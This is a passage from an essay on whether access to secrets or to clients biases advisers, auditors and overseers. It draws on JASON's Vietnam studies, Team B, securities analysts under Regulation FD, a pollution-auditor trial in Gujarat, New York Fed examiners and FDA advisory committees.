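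The generals largely ignored the report, but Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, attached its conclusions to a memo to President Johnson opposing heavier bombing. Johnson was not persuaded. The government did partly adopt another of the scientists' proposals, a barrier of electronic sensors along the northern edge of South Vietnam. The scientists had offered it as a better way than bombing to cut the enemy's supplies. The barrier grew into a large system of electronic warfare, and the bombing continued.

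One of the study's leaders later resigned from all his government advisory posts. "I was a dupe," he told Primack and von Hippel, and said the military would twist any advice it received. A second JASON study in December 1967 again found the bombing ineffective, so there is no sign that the group softened its conclusion to please the Pentagon.

The decision to argue only about effectiveness is harder to judge. It may have been a sensible way to reach officials who would have ignored a moral argument. It may also show how advisers come to ask only how best to do what the host wants, in this case fight the war, and stop asking whether the host should do it at all. Someone who compared only the group's technical findings over time would miss that kind of value drift.

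The members did not make their findings public; newspapers and publishers did so in 1971, when they printed the Pentagon Papers. Opponents of the war then turned on the scientists, and JASON members at Columbia University received threatening phone calls and hate mail. They were being punished for having advised at all, even though they had advised stopping the bombing. Such attacks make the host's approval more valuable to an adviser, because the adviser has fewer friends elsewhere.

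JASON survived, and its later history shows the value of having more than one possible sponsor. The group chooses its own members, and in 2002 it refused to admit people whom DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, wanted to add. DARPA ended its support, and another Pentagon office took over the funding. When the Pentagon dropped JASON's main contract in 2019, the agency that maintains American nuclear warheads took over as sponsor.

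### A plea to Kissinger

After Ellsberg's leak in June 1971, Nixon wanted tighter control of secrets. His chief of staff, H. R. Haldeman, wrote in his diary on 1 July that the president wanted a new top level of classification open to only a hundred people, and ad hoc clearances for outsiders (Nixon Library, 1971).

A week later Francis Bator, a Harvard economist who had worked in Johnson's White House, wrote to Henry Kissinger. Bator had heard that the White House might cut off outsiders' clearances, and he asked Kissinger to prevent an overreaction. His letter is in a declassified file, *Letter to Francis M. Bator from Henry A. Kissinger* (1971).

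He argued that the government could call on people with current clearances immediately, whereas a new investigation cost about $10,000 and took time. He also thought many experienced people would refuse routine requests for help if they had to fill in the forms again and have officials ask their neighbours whether they had started drinking heavily. He believed a long list of cleared people did little harm because of the need-to-know rule.

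Bator's best argument was that if the government shortened the list of people with clearances, it would be more tempted to keep critics off it. An administration would find it easier to refuse someone a clearance for political reasons than to cancel one they already had. He worried most about younger people who could not call Kissinger to complain, and who might never learn that an official had marked their file.

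Other parts of the letter show more about what access meant to him. He admitted that he had not looked at a classified document for many months, yet he wanted the "right set of outsiders" kept "casually informed" even when they had no definable need to know. He named himself among the people he would not bother to recheck, unless they turned up "making speeches, eyes bulging, on Hyde Park corner". The joke treated public protest as a sign that someone had become unreliable. In a postscript he mentioned that he would soon testify to a congressional subcommittee and that a briefing from government staff would be useful. Access would help him speak with more authority in public.

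Kissinger's staff were less impressed. In a covering memo, they described Bator as pleading and remarked that he "modestly includes himself" among the right outsiders. They enclosed a "non-substantive reply", which Kissinger signed. It thanked Bator for his "timely and welcome" views but made no promises.

The file is direct evidence that an adviser prized access and would ask a powerful friend to protect it. *Kissinger and Ellsberg in Vietnam* (Bass, 2021) quotes an interview in which Ellsberg described full-time officials in stronger terms, saying that the men he worked for at the Pentagon were addicted to secret information and could lose access to it within minutes. But Bator's letter does not show that he changed any advice to keep his clearance. He was objecting to a White House policy, though privately and with a good deal of flattery. A person can value access for selfish reasons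 and still be right that the public benefits from it.

### The case against inside advice

In *Advice and Dissent* (1974), the physicists Joel Primack and Frank von Hippel studied several American controversies over technology, including the supersonic airliner, missile defence, pesticides and artificial sweeteners. They found that in every case officials ignored or publicly misrepresented much of the most important technical advice. They also found that scientists' public activities influenced the outcomes more than confidential advice did.

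Von Hippel and Primack's most damaging example concerns artificial sweeteners, not military secrets. In October 1969 the health secretary, Robert Finch, had to ban sweeteners called cyclamates from food because they caused cancer in animals. Despite protests from the Food and Drug Administration, he let manufacturers keep selling them without prescription as a treatment for diabetes and obesity. He then convened an advisory committee, which concluded that the medical benefits outweighed the possible harm. After a congressional investigation attacked the decision, the committee met again. It had received essentially no new evidence, von Hippel and Primack write, but this time it found no acceptable evidence that cyclamates worked against either condition.

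The committee reviewed the same studies twice and gave the answer the department it advised needed only the first time, which makes it look captured. The members may have read the studies more carefully once Congress was watching, but that would still mean they had been careless when the convenient answer was the one Finch had already chosen.

Primack and von Hippel also examined the reasons advisers gave for staying silent. Some compared themselves to lawyers, who owe their clients confidentiality. The two physicists replied that a lawyer serves one side in a dispute, so an adviser who accepts the comparison is treating Congress and the public as the government's opponents. Other advisers argued that the president is responsible for policy because the whole country elects the president, so an adviser need only keep the president well informed. Primack and von Hippel called this a theory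 of elected dictatorship, since voters cannot judge a president's decisions if they never see the facts behind them.

They took the effectiveness trap more seriously, but thought that advisers in it made a predictable mistake. An adviser in the middle of a political fight learns how hard it is to achieve anything, and may cut their hopes for that fight by a factor of ten. Their hopes for next year's fight stay high because they haven't experienced it yet. Speaking now therefore looks futile compared with what they expect to achieve later, so they save their influence for a fight that will look just as hopeless when it comes. Von Hippel and Primack warned advisers not to confuse prestige with influence.

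They proposed two limits on advisers' confidentiality: advisers should tell the public about government policies that seriously threaten its health or welfare, and should speak out when officials distort a public debate by misrepresenting or suppressing information.

### The insiders' reply

Advisers who defended confidentiality could point to decisions that their private advice had changed. Some of the best examples are in Primack and von Hippel's chapter on missile defence in *Advice and Dissent*. Eisenhower declined to deploy an antiballistic missile system because his science advisers thought the technology inadequate. Kennedy attacked that decision during the 1960 election campaign, but once he was in office, his own science advisers quickly convinced him that the technology still was not ready.

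George Kistiakowsky, who had advised Eisenhower, recalled in The Harvard Crimson's *Presidential Advisors Why So Much Secrecy* (1971) that he had helped to stop an earlier proposal for a supersonic airliner in about 1959 or 1960. That proposal never became a national controversy. Primack and von Hippel chose issues that had become public debates, so they would tend to miss cases where private advice had worked early. They can show that confidential advice failed in the cases they studied, but not that it usually fails.

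Primack and von Hippel (1974), in *The Uses and Limitations of Science Advisors*, did describe one success. In 1962 Garwin gave the president's science committee copies of Rachel Carson's articles on the dangers of pesticides and urged it to investigate. The resulting report recommended phasing out the most persistent chemicals. Primack and von Hippel credit the report with starting a change in federal policy, but add that the government would probably never have asked for the review if Carson had not alarmed the public first.

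Private advice had much less effect against strong political pressure. In 1967 McNamara brought past and present science advisers and Pentagon research directors to meet Johnson, who was under attack for not building a missile defence. All but one opposed building it. Johnson approved a limited system designed to stop Chinese missiles. In his speech announcing it, McNamara cited the scientists' unanimous opposition to a larger system aimed at Soviet missiles, but did not mention that nearly all of them had opposed the limited system too.

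Confidentiality made this possible, because listeners had no record to check. Several of the scientists later took the argument to Congress and the public. Primack and von Hippel found that advisers rarely did this. In the cases they studied, advisers directly contradicted officials only when the officials had misrepresented them by name.

Eisenhower refused to release a report on military preparedness, arguing that presidents could get such advice only by keeping it confidential. But the committee that wrote the report wanted him to publish a version without the military secrets. When advisers ask for their advice to be published, it is a good sign that the people they advise are keeping it secret to protect themselves, not the advisers.

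### Advisers chosen for their views

Primack and von Hippel write that presidents routinely picked science advisers who shared their politics. During a 1969 hearing on missile defence, Senator William Fulbright asked the defence secretary, Melvin Laird, to name independent scientists who supported the plan. Laird named eight. The committee invited four, and one declined, saying his opinions would be "dangerously unqualified". The other three supported deployment but did not try to answer the critics' technical objections. Two of them wanted the system as a first step towards a much larger one that Nixon had rejected.

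The best-known case of selection came in 1976. Critics thought the CIA's annual estimates understated Soviet military strength. The agency's director, George H. W. Bush, agreed to let outsiders examine the same secret intelligence and write competing estimates. The most controversial group, which became known as Team B, studied Soviet strategic aims under Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian. According to its own report, the organisers had chosen members known to take a darker view of the Soviet threat than most government analysts did.

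Team B concluded that the CIA had been too complacent, and that Soviet leaders wanted military superiority, not just security. Accounts of its work reached the press within weeks. The Senate's intelligence committee later criticised the one-sided choice of members. Some of Team B's predictions were far too high. For example, it suggested that the Soviet Union might have about 500 of a new type of bomber by early 1984, but the real figure was less than half that.

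The members held similar opinions before they saw the files, so these errors do not show that access distorted their judgement. Their criticism of the CIA did not stop Pipes from joining the National Security Council staff under President Reagan, or other members from taking government posts. Advisers who harshly criticise the agency whose files they read can still be telling a powerful group of officials what it wants to hear.

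The pressure for the exercise had come partly from the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of part-time outsiders who review the intelligence agencies for the president. Eisenhower created its forerunner in 1956. Members can see highly secret material from across the agencies, but they depend entirely on the president, who appoints and can dismiss them. Carter abolished the board in 1977, and Reagan revived it in 1981.

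Brent Scowcroft, a retired general and former national security adviser, chaired the board under George W. Bush. In August 2002 he published a newspaper article opposing an invasion of Iraq. Bush kept him on until his appointment ran out at the end of 2004, then did not renew it. The delay makes it hard to prove that Scowcroft lost the post because of the article. The case also shows how a host can drop a critic without giving a reason, by waiting for the critic's term to end.

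The board, now called the President's Intelligence Advisory Board, has sometimes criticised the agencies in public. In 2023 it supported renewing a major surveillance power but recommended that the FBI lose part of its authority to search the resulting data for information about Americans. After returning to office, President Trump chose Devin Nunes, a political ally who had led the House intelligence committee, to chair the board. In February 2025 he filled other seats with former aides and supporters. An outsider who compared the board's advice before and after such a change would learn more about the presidents who chose its members than about the effects of access.

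### Legislators who oversee in secret

Members of legislative intelligence committees have a stronger position. In the United States, the intelligence agencies can neither appoint nor dismiss them. Critics have still accused the committees of siding with the agencies they oversee, especially after Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, revealed in 2013 that the government was collecting records of most Americans' phone calls.

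Dianne Feinstein, who chaired the Senate committee, defended the programme, and her committee approved a bill that would have continued it with some new limits. Two other members, Ron Wyden and Mark Udall, had warned in 2011 that Americans would be shocked to learn how the government was interpreting its surveillance powers, but secrecy rules prevented them from explaining what they meant. They had access to the same kind of briefings as Feinstein, so secret information alone cannot explain why most of the committee supported the programme.

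The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, could also read the classified record. In 2014 a majority of its members reported that they had found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the telephone records had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. That weakens the idea that Feinstein had simply learned how valuable the programme was. It does not show whether her views drifted while she served on the committee or whether she already held them when she joined.

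She was not generally submissive either. In the same period her committee investigated the CIA's secret detention programme. In a Senate speech in March 2014, she accused the agency of searching computers her staff were using. That December the committee published a long and damning summary of its findings.

In 2007, Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee reported that it had found no evidence of British complicity in extraordinary rendition, the secret American transfer of detainees. In 2018, after Parliament had strengthened its powers, the committee reported dozens of cases in which British agencies had helped to pay for, suggested, planned or agreed to such operations. Its membership had also changed, and the prime minister could still require redactions. But the later members had examined far more documents. Poor access can make an overseer look captured, and it may explain the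 mild finding of 2007 better than misplaced loyalty does.

### What the cases support

| Case | What they saw | What they advised | Did they speak outside? | What happened to their access | What it best supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General Advisory Committee, 1949 | Nuclear weapons work and military briefings | Against a crash hydrogen bomb programme | No, but they asked for a public statement | Most kept it; Oppenheimer lost his clearance in 1954 | Independence |
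| President's Science Advisory Committee, 1957–73 | Military secrets and internal reviews | Against missile defence and, in Garwin's panel, the airliner | Some members and former members did | Nixon abolished the committee; Garwin kept advising elsewhere | Independence; DuBridge's reversal as an official fits drift or loyalty |
| JASON, 1966–67 | Classified material on the Vietnam War | The bombing was ineffective; build a barrier | No; the press published the report in 1971 | It continued, later under new sponsors | Independence on the findings, possible drift in the question |
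| Team B, 1976 | The CIA's secret intelligence | The Soviet threat was greater than the CIA thought | Its conclusions reached the press | Several members later joined the government | Selection |
| President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, since 1956 | Secrets from across the agencies | Varied, mostly in secret | Rarely; Scowcroft did in 2002 | Presidents abolished, revived and refilled it | Selection |
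| Legislative intelligence committees | Classified briefings and files | Defended some programmes and condemned others | Yes, within secrecy rules | Members kept their seats | Independence in some inquiries, possible drift or selection in others |

The evidence that advisers' views shifted toward their hosts' is weaker than the evidence that advisers kept quiet in public. The clearest individual case is DuBridge, who reversed his stated view after his host had decided, and the clearest group case is the cyclamates committee, whose advice followed its host's needs. But even DuBridge may have changed only what he was willing to say, and neither case shows that fear of losing access was the cause. Many other advisers kept their opinions for years but voiced them only in private, which left officials free to ignore or misquote them.

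People remember these cases because something dramatic happened, such as a leak, a hearing or a dismissal, but they are a tiny part of the advisory system. Primack and von Hippel counted about 800 committees, with some 8,000 scientists, working through the National Research Council in the early 1970s, and that was less than half of the system. History books are unlikely to mention advisers who quietly stopped a bad project or quietly stopped objecting.

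Dramatic cases also make punishment look more common than it is. Suppose 100 advisers criticise their hosts in public and 10 lose their access. If historians record all 10 of those but only 9 of the other 90, more than half of the recorded critics will have lost access, although the true rate was one in ten. An adviser who relied on such a history would overestimate the risk of criticising a host and might keep quiet as a result.

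## What has been measured where access or business can be withdrawn

Securities analysts, pollution auditors and drug advisers make thousands of routine judgements that researchers can count and often check against the facts. The companies they judge may control something they want, such as information, repeat business or a consulting fee. Their positions are not quite the same as that of an unpaid adviser reading secret files, but each group stands to lose something different, so comparing them gives some idea of which possible losses affect judgement.

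### Analysts who need managers to talk to them

An analyst at a brokerage firm forecasts companies' profits and tells investors whether to buy or sell the shares. Until 2000, managers of American companies commonly gave private briefings to analysts they liked. These briefings could help an analyst forecast better than rivals, and accurate analysts were more likely to keep their jobs. This is the closest parallel to an adviser with privileged access, because analysts were rewarded with access for being friendly to managers.

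*Rationality and Analysts' Forecast Bias* (Lim, 2001) showed why even an analyst who cares only about accuracy might flatter a company. Suppose an honest analyst who gets no help from managers forecasts earnings per share with a typical error of 10 cents. The average squared error, a common measure of inaccuracy, is then 100. If the analyst instead adds 3 cents to please the managers, and they respond by answering questions, the random part of the error might fall to 8 cents. The average squared error would then be 8² + 3², or 73, so the biased forecast would be more accurate than the honest one.

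More generally, if the analyst adds a bias b and the squared random error that remains is v(b), the analyst wants to minimise b² + v(b). The best bias is b = −v′(b)/2, half the rate at which flattery reduces v. It is zero only if flattery gets the analyst no information.

Lim found that real forecasts were too optimistic, and that the optimism varied between analysts and companies as his model predicted. But he didn't observe analysts' conversations with managers, and optimism can have other causes. The accounting researcher Steve Glover gave more than 150 MBA students the same background information about a company, according to BYU, the Utah university where he worked. The students had no managers to please, but their forecasts were still biased. Some of the bias in analysts' forecasts may therefore be unintentional.

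Ke and Yu (2006), in *The Effect of Issuing Biased Earnings Forecasts on Analysts' Access to Management*, looked directly for evidence that analysts are rewarded for biased forecasts. They reasoned that analysts help managers most by forecasting too optimistically early in the year and slightly too pessimistically by the end. Executives can usually sell their own shares only after the company announces its earnings, and the share price tends to do better if those earnings beat the latest forecasts.

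The two researchers sorted 228,904 sets of annual forecasts, made between 1983 and 2000, by whether the first and last forecasts were above the company's eventual earnings. About 26% started too high and ended too low or exactly right. The analysts who made these sets gave more accurate final forecasts than others covering the same company, by 6.5 points on a scale from 0 (least accurate) to 100 (most accurate). If 21 analysts cover a company, about the average in the data, that is little more than one place in the ranking.

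These analysts also kept their jobs more often. By Ke and Yu's measure, 15% of analysts lost their jobs in an average year. The risk was about one percentage point lower for an analyst who used the pattern at a quarter more of the companies they covered. Analysts who were always optimistic got no such benefits. The benefits were generally larger where executives were selling many of their own shares and where earnings were hard to predict, as one would expect if managers were trading information for helpful forecasts. They also appeared at brokerages that did no investment banking, so the hope of winning banking business can't be the whole explanation.

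One objection is that companies can create this pattern without telling anyone anything. If managers adjust the accounts to beat the latest forecasts by a cent, every analyst whose last forecast was slightly low will look accurate. In a related pattern, companies narrowly beat forecasts far more often than they narrowly miss them. *Are Analyst Forecast Errors Really Kinky?* attributes about 66% of this imbalance to analysts, who respond to good news by raising their earnings forecasts too little while raising their share price targets in the same report. Investors hear the good news, and the company still gets an earnings forecast it can beat. Analysts therefore probably play a large part in the pattern, but this doesn't prove that managers reward them with information.

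The measure of lost jobs is also rough. More than nine in ten of the analysts whom Ke and Yu counted as fired had disappeared from the database, and some may have left for something better. But if the finding is right, analysts who refuse to please managers leave the profession sooner, so those who remain become friendlier to managers on average even if no individual changes. This selection happens after appointment, and someone studying advisers over time could easily mistake it for value drift.

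For several years, one experiment seemed to show that analysts please managers knowingly. *Relationship Incentives and the Optimistic/Pessimistic Pattern in Analysts' Forecasts* (Libby, Hunton and colleagues, 2008) reported on 81 experienced analysts. The pattern was stronger when the analysts had a good relationship with management than when they only had to be accurate, and they said afterwards that they were aware of it. But James Hunton had gathered the data, and his university later found that he had committed misconduct in two other articles. According to the *Retraction Statement* (2015), his co-authors concluded that nobody could confirm the data were valid. Hunton insisted that they were, but said the firm that had supplied them no longer existed. A related article by Tan, Libby and Hunton (2015) was also retracted. Neither article should count as evidence, although people may be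 tempted to keep citing the result because it fits so well with the other studies.

### What the fair disclosure rule changed

In October 2000 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, introduced Regulation Fair Disclosure. The rule requires a company that gives important unpublished information to certain people to publish it as well. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine lists those people as brokers and their analysts, investment managers, and shareholders who are likely to trade on what they hear. The rule took away much of what managers could offer a friendly analyst, so if access was behind the favouritism, the favouritism should have shrunk.

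*Favorable versus Unfavorable Recommendations* (Chen and Matsumoto, 2006) compared analysts' accuracy before and after they changed their advice on a share. The data covered roughly 20,000 recommendations from September 1993 to June 2002 (University of Washington, *Stock analysts likely punished for unfavorable recommendations*, 2006). Before Regulation FD, the 2000 US rule against selective disclosure, accuracy relative to rivals improved more for analysts who upgraded a share than for those who downgraded one. Matsumoto describes how managers could shut out a critic by refusing to return calls, cancelling meetings or ignoring the analyst's questions during conference calls.

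Information from managers explains upgraders' better forecasts more convincingly than the possibility that analysts upgrade companies they have been studying closely, and that the studying improves their forecasts. Analysts would have kept studying companies after the rule took effect in October 2000, but Chen and Matsumoto found no significant difference between upgraders and downgraders after that date. Their data ended less than two years later, however, so they could have missed a smaller amount of favouritism that survived.

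Some selective access did survive, in a form that the rule allowed. Anyone can listen to companies' conference calls about their results, but managers decide who may ask a question. Mayew (2008), in *Evidence of management discrimination among analysts during earnings conference calls*, studied transcripts from after the rule and found that analysts with more favourable recommendations were more likely to ask a question. Analysts who downgraded a share got fewer chances to speak, unless they were prestigious. The main weakness is that transcripts don't show who tried to ask a question and failed, so some pessimistic analysts may not have tried.

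Eleven analysts covered Sealed Air, the maker of Bubble Wrap, in April 2007, but only a favoured few took part in its conference call, according to *Playing Favorites*. *Casting Conference Calls*, a later version of the same research, found that companies that mostly call on optimistic analysts later report more disappointing earnings and correct their accounts more often. An investor who bet against these companies and on those that did not do this could have earned up to 1.49% a month more than expected. Choosing a friendly audience was a sign that the company had something to hide, and a ministry that suddenly becomes choosy about which advisers it briefs may deserve the same suspicion.

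Access to managers also stayed valuable. Markov and Subasi (2014), in *Access to Management and the Informativeness of Analyst Research*, studied conferences where brokerages introduce investors to company managers. When an analyst changed a recommendation on a company, its share price moved more if the analyst's firm hosted that company at its conferences. Brown, Call and colleagues (2013) sent surveys to 3,341 analysts. The 365 who answered rated private communication with managers as more useful than their own primary research. The response rate was only 11%, and analysts with good contacts may have been more willing to talk about them.

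In the same survey, analysts reported that a forecast well below everyone else's often raised their credibility with their investor clients. Those clients can read the analysts' work, check it a few months later and reward candour. Advisers whose reports are secret have no such audience, so the host's displeasure may influence them more than it does analysts.

Ke and Yu point out that the rule still allows managers to share small unpublished details, which an analyst can combine with other information to work out something important. Companies may also break the rule. *SEC Charges Regulation FD Violation for Selective Disclosure to Analysts* (Parrino, Dye and colleagues, 2021) describes an SEC lawsuit alleging that in 2016 AT&T privately gave analysts unpublished figures so that they would lower their revenue forecasts before the company announced its results. AT&T fought the case, then settled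 in 2022 for $6.25 million without admitting wrongdoing.

Chen and Palmon found in *Analyst Recommendations Respond More Symmetrically to Major News after Regulation FD* that analysts' responses to good and bad news have become more even. But they compared the years before 2000 with the years after both Regulation FD and a 2003 legal settlement over biased research at the ten largest securities firms, so either reform could have caused the change.

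### Auditors whom the factory chose and paid

The strongest experiment on assessors who can lose their clients comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. Each factory chose and paid its auditor, and could hire a different one the following year.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year trial of a different system. It included 473 factories in and around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, according to 3ie, an organisation that funds evaluations of development programmes. The researchers chose 233 of them at random for the new system and left the rest with the old one. The reform had four parts:

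- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditors a flat fee, set high enough to cover real measurements and a modest profit.
- Independent engineers returned to a random sample of factories and repeated the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned a bonus for accurate reports.

Under the old system, auditors reported that about 7% of factories broke the limit for particles in the air. The engineers' measurements showed that about 59% did. False readings tended to fall just below the legal limit, and in some cases the auditor may never have taken a reading. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory was within the limit. Factories then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread between factories, and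 the dirtiest factories made the largest cuts.

Some auditors worked for factories in both groups at the same time. They reported truthfully on the factories in the new system and kept making false reports about the others. An auditor whose standards had slowly slipped, as the theory of moral seduction describes, should have been lenient with both groups. These auditors could tell a true reading from a false one, and they reported whichever the arrangement rewarded.

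The main objection is that the reform changed four things together. Random assignment removed the factory's power to dismiss a strict auditor, but the repeat measurements might have made auditors honest even if factories had kept that power. The trial shows that the whole package worked but can't show how much each part contributed. Pollution readings are also easier to check than most advice, because an engineer can measure a chimney again. No such measurement can test a panel's judgement that a weapon or a policy is wise.

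### Examiners who work inside the bank

The Federal Reserve Bank of New York supervises several of the largest American banks, and some of its examiners have worked full-time inside them. Anthropic has compared its embedded evaluators to such examiners. The banks do not choose the examiners or pay their salaries, and the law entitles examiners to see the documents they ask for. These examiners should have been tough on the banks if only fees and the threat of exclusion weakened an examiner's judgement.

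In 2009 the New York Fed's president, William Dudley, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, to find out why its supervisors had not done more before the financial crisis. Beim's team interviewed staff in confidence. Many thought supervisors had deferred too much to the banks, and so had been less aggressive in finding problems and following them up. "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in," one said. Beim also described employees who were afraid to contradict their superiors, and a search for consensus that weakened objections.

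In three weeks, an examiner can learn from colleagues how people in the job behave but has very little time to grow fond of the bankers. This therefore looks more like a culture that newcomers joined than a gradual change in each of them. The evidence is limited because Beim relied on interviews in one institution after a disaster, when people were looking for an explanation, and had no comparison group of examiners who worked under different conditions.

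The New York Fed hired Carmen Segarra, a lawyer, in October 2011 to examine Goldman Sachs, and she secretly recorded about 46 hours of conversations. ProPublica, a news organisation, and the radio programme *This American Life* released excerpts in 2014. In one, examiners discussed a deal in which Goldman helped the Spanish bank Santander look better capitalised than it was. The Fed's most senior examiner at Goldman called it "legal but shady". The team questioned Goldman about the deal rather gently. Afterwards one examiner suggested telling Goldman not to take the questions as criticism, to avoid discouraging it from disclosing such deals.

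That remark is direct evidence that an overseer considered softening a message to protect access. The examiners had a legal right to Goldman's documents, but they could demand only the ones they knew existed and depended on the bank to volunteer the rest. Overseers with a permanent right of access therefore still have a reason to be polite.

The New York Fed dismissed Segarra after seven months. She said it was for refusing to change her finding that Goldman lacked an adequate policy on conflicts of interest. The New York Fed denied this and cited her performance. In 2014 a federal judge dismissed her lawsuit because the law she relied on did not cover her complaint, so the court never decided whose account was true. The published excerpts come from one examiner's recordings at one bank, and her more experienced colleagues may have had good reasons to disagree with her.

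Later statistical work has mostly compared supervisory agencies, and there is less on how examiners change during their years at a bank. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) used a rule that makes state and federal supervisors take turns examining the same American banks on a fixed schedule. Federal supervisors lowered banks' ratings almost twice as often as state supervisors did. Banks failed more often in states where the local supervisors were more lenient, so the leniency probably did not come from better local knowledge. The study found that it came partly from state supervisors giving more weight to the local economy, and found no sign that supervisors were hoping for jobs in banking. This is good evidence that a bank's rating depends partly on who examines it, but state agencies also had fewer resources, and a difference between agencies does not show that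 individual examiners' judgement shifts over time.

Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, come closer to measuring familiarity. They analysed nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions at factories in 66 countries and found that teams reported fewer violations when one of their members had inspected the factory before. This pattern would justify a rotation rule if familiarity explains it, but the factories may simply have improved since the earlier visit.

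### Drug advisers with ties to companies

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks committees of outside experts whether it should approve new drugs, and shows them company data that may not have been published. The drug company can't end that access, because the FDA grants it. But some members have worked as consultants for drug companies or own shares in them. Researchers can therefore use their votes to study the influence of money separately from the threat of losing access.

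Lurie and colleagues (2006), in *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure*, examined the transcripts of 221 meetings held from 2001 to 2004. At 73% of them, at least one member or voting consultant declared a conflict of interest, but committee members stepped aside in only 1% of their appearances. The researchers could analyse votes at 76 meetings, but could use only 23 of those for an overall comparison of individuals, because at the others the vote was unanimous or nobody had a conflict.

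Pham-Kanter (2014), in *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees*, had data on 15,739 votes by 1,379 members at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011. This was enough to separate members with ties to a single company from those with ties to several.

| Adviser's financial tie | Study | Link with voting for the drug |
|---|---|---|
| The drug's maker | Lurie and colleagues | 0.74 times as likely, but the plausible range runs from 0.39 to 1.39 |
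| A competitor of the maker | Lurie and colleagues | 1.20 times as likely |
| Either of these | Lurie and colleagues | 1.10 times as likely |
| The maker and no other company | Pham-Kanter | About a 63% chance, against 52% for members with no ties |
| A seat on an advisory board for the maker and no other company | Pham-Kanter | About an 84% chance |
| The maker and its competitors | Pham-Kanter | No bias found |

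The result for competitors is odd, because an adviser paid by a rival company has a reason to vote against the drug. Lurie and colleagues suggest that people who work with any drug company may be more sympathetic to the industry. If so, the tie is a sign of that sympathy rather than its cause. Only 11 usable meetings included somebody with a tie to the drug's own maker, so the first result is very weak evidence either way.

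Pham-Kanter's results suggest that dependence on one company matters more than industry money in general. An adviser with five clients has less to lose by annoying one of them. But companies choose their advisers, and are likely to invite experts who already admire their drugs onto their advisory boards. Neither study compared the same person's votes before and after a tie began, so this selection could explain much of the difference.

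A bias of this size rarely changes a decision. The median meeting in Lurie's data had nine committee members and four voting consultants. If two of those 13 people had ties only to the maker, and each was 11 percentage points more likely to vote for the drug, the maker would gain about a fifth of a vote on average. Lurie and colleagues tested this by excluding the votes of everyone with a conflict. The vote became less favourable to the drug at 31 meetings and more favourable at 8, but the outcome never changed.

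At a 2005 meeting outside the study's sample, advisers considered three painkillers suspected of causing heart attacks. Those who had consulted for the makers cast 93% of their votes in favour of the drugs, compared with 56% for advisers without conflicts. Without the consultants' votes, the committee would instead have recommended taking two of the three drugs off the market. Close votes with many conflicted members are rare, but they are where a modest bias does the most harm.

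*Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts* presents the most serious challenge. It found a weak link between conflicts and votes for approval when it used the FDA's narrow definition, but with a broader definition, members with conflicts were significantly less likely to vote for approval. Characteristics such as a member's level of expertise predicted votes better than money did. If the direction of the effect depends on how a researcher defines a tie, the average effect of all ties is uncertain. Pham-Kanter's finding about exclusive ties is more specific and may still hold, but it needs a test that follows individuals over time.

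### How much applies to an unpaid adviser

Ruth Hale, the invented engineer on the fuel depot's safety panel, takes no fee and keeps her ordinary job. The evidence on how managers treat analysts applies directly to her, because the ministry, like a company's managers, can decide whose calls to return and how much to volunteer, and has the same reasons to favour its friends. The evidence on how analysts themselves behave is less certain to apply, because inside information helped them earn a living. It would apply if Hale ran a consultancy whose clients valued her for being well informed, since she would then profit from her access even though the ministry didn't pay her.

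The Gujarat trial found by far the largest distortion, but it involved fees and repeat business, so we can learn little from its numbers about someone who really has neither. However, money that goes to an adviser's organisation is easy to overlook, and a volunteer whose employer depends on the host's grants is more like the Gujarat auditors than like Hale. Lurie and colleagues found at least 32 cases in which a patient group spoke at a hearing and acknowledged funding from a company that the meeting could affect. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026), in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, point out that the FDA has given less attention to such ties than to those of its scientific advisers.

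Familiarity doesn't depend on pay, so it should affect volunteers as much as anyone else who spends as much time with the host. But the evidence for it is the weakest, and it comes mostly from people who were constantly with the organisation they judged. Hale's panel might meet for ten days a year, while a bank examiner could have a desk in the bank. Hale's dependence on what the ministry chooses to mention is closer to the examiners' position, and it would begin at her first meeting.

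For an unpaid adviser, a future job may be the largest sum of money at stake, and the evidence on its influence is mixed. Analysts who cover banks are more likely to start too optimistic and end too pessimistic when the bank is a possible future employer. But Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, found that more American bank supervisors left for private jobs when enforcement was strict. Banks may have wanted people who understood the rules causing them trouble. Hale could therefore improve her prospects by being a demanding critic if the depot's contractors hire engineers for their skill, but if they hire for goodwill at the ministry, she has a reason to be lenient even though she is unpaid.

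## Deciding whether access is worth having, and how much

Because access brings all the pressures described so far, a host and the adviser it invites should first ask whether the advice needs it. Researchers have tested whether people who have read secret files give better advice than people who haven't, mainly by studying forecasts of world events, because these can later be checked against what happened.

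### Forecasters without clearances

In 2010 IARPA, which funds research for the American intelligence agencies, helped launch a prediction market on their classified network. Participants used points to trade shares in possible events, such as a North Korean nuclear test by a certain date. Each share was worth one point if the event happened, so a share trading at 0.6 implied a chance of about 60%. Some 4,300 people made about 190,000 forecasts before the funding ended in 2020, according to *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022).

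IARPA also ran a tournament for teams of researchers. *Forecasting tournaments* (2014) describes more than 200 questions, on subjects from oil prices to leadership changes in Russia and Zimbabwe. The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock, won using thousands of volunteers from outside the agencies. Each year it named the most accurate 2% "superforecasters".

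In November 2013, David Ignatius reported in *More Chatter Than Needed*, a Washington Post column, that the project's top forecasters had done "about 30 percent better than the average" for analysts who could read intercepted messages and other secrets. He attributed the finding to an unnamed participant in the project. People have repeated the figure ever since, often describing it as a victory of superforecasters over spies.

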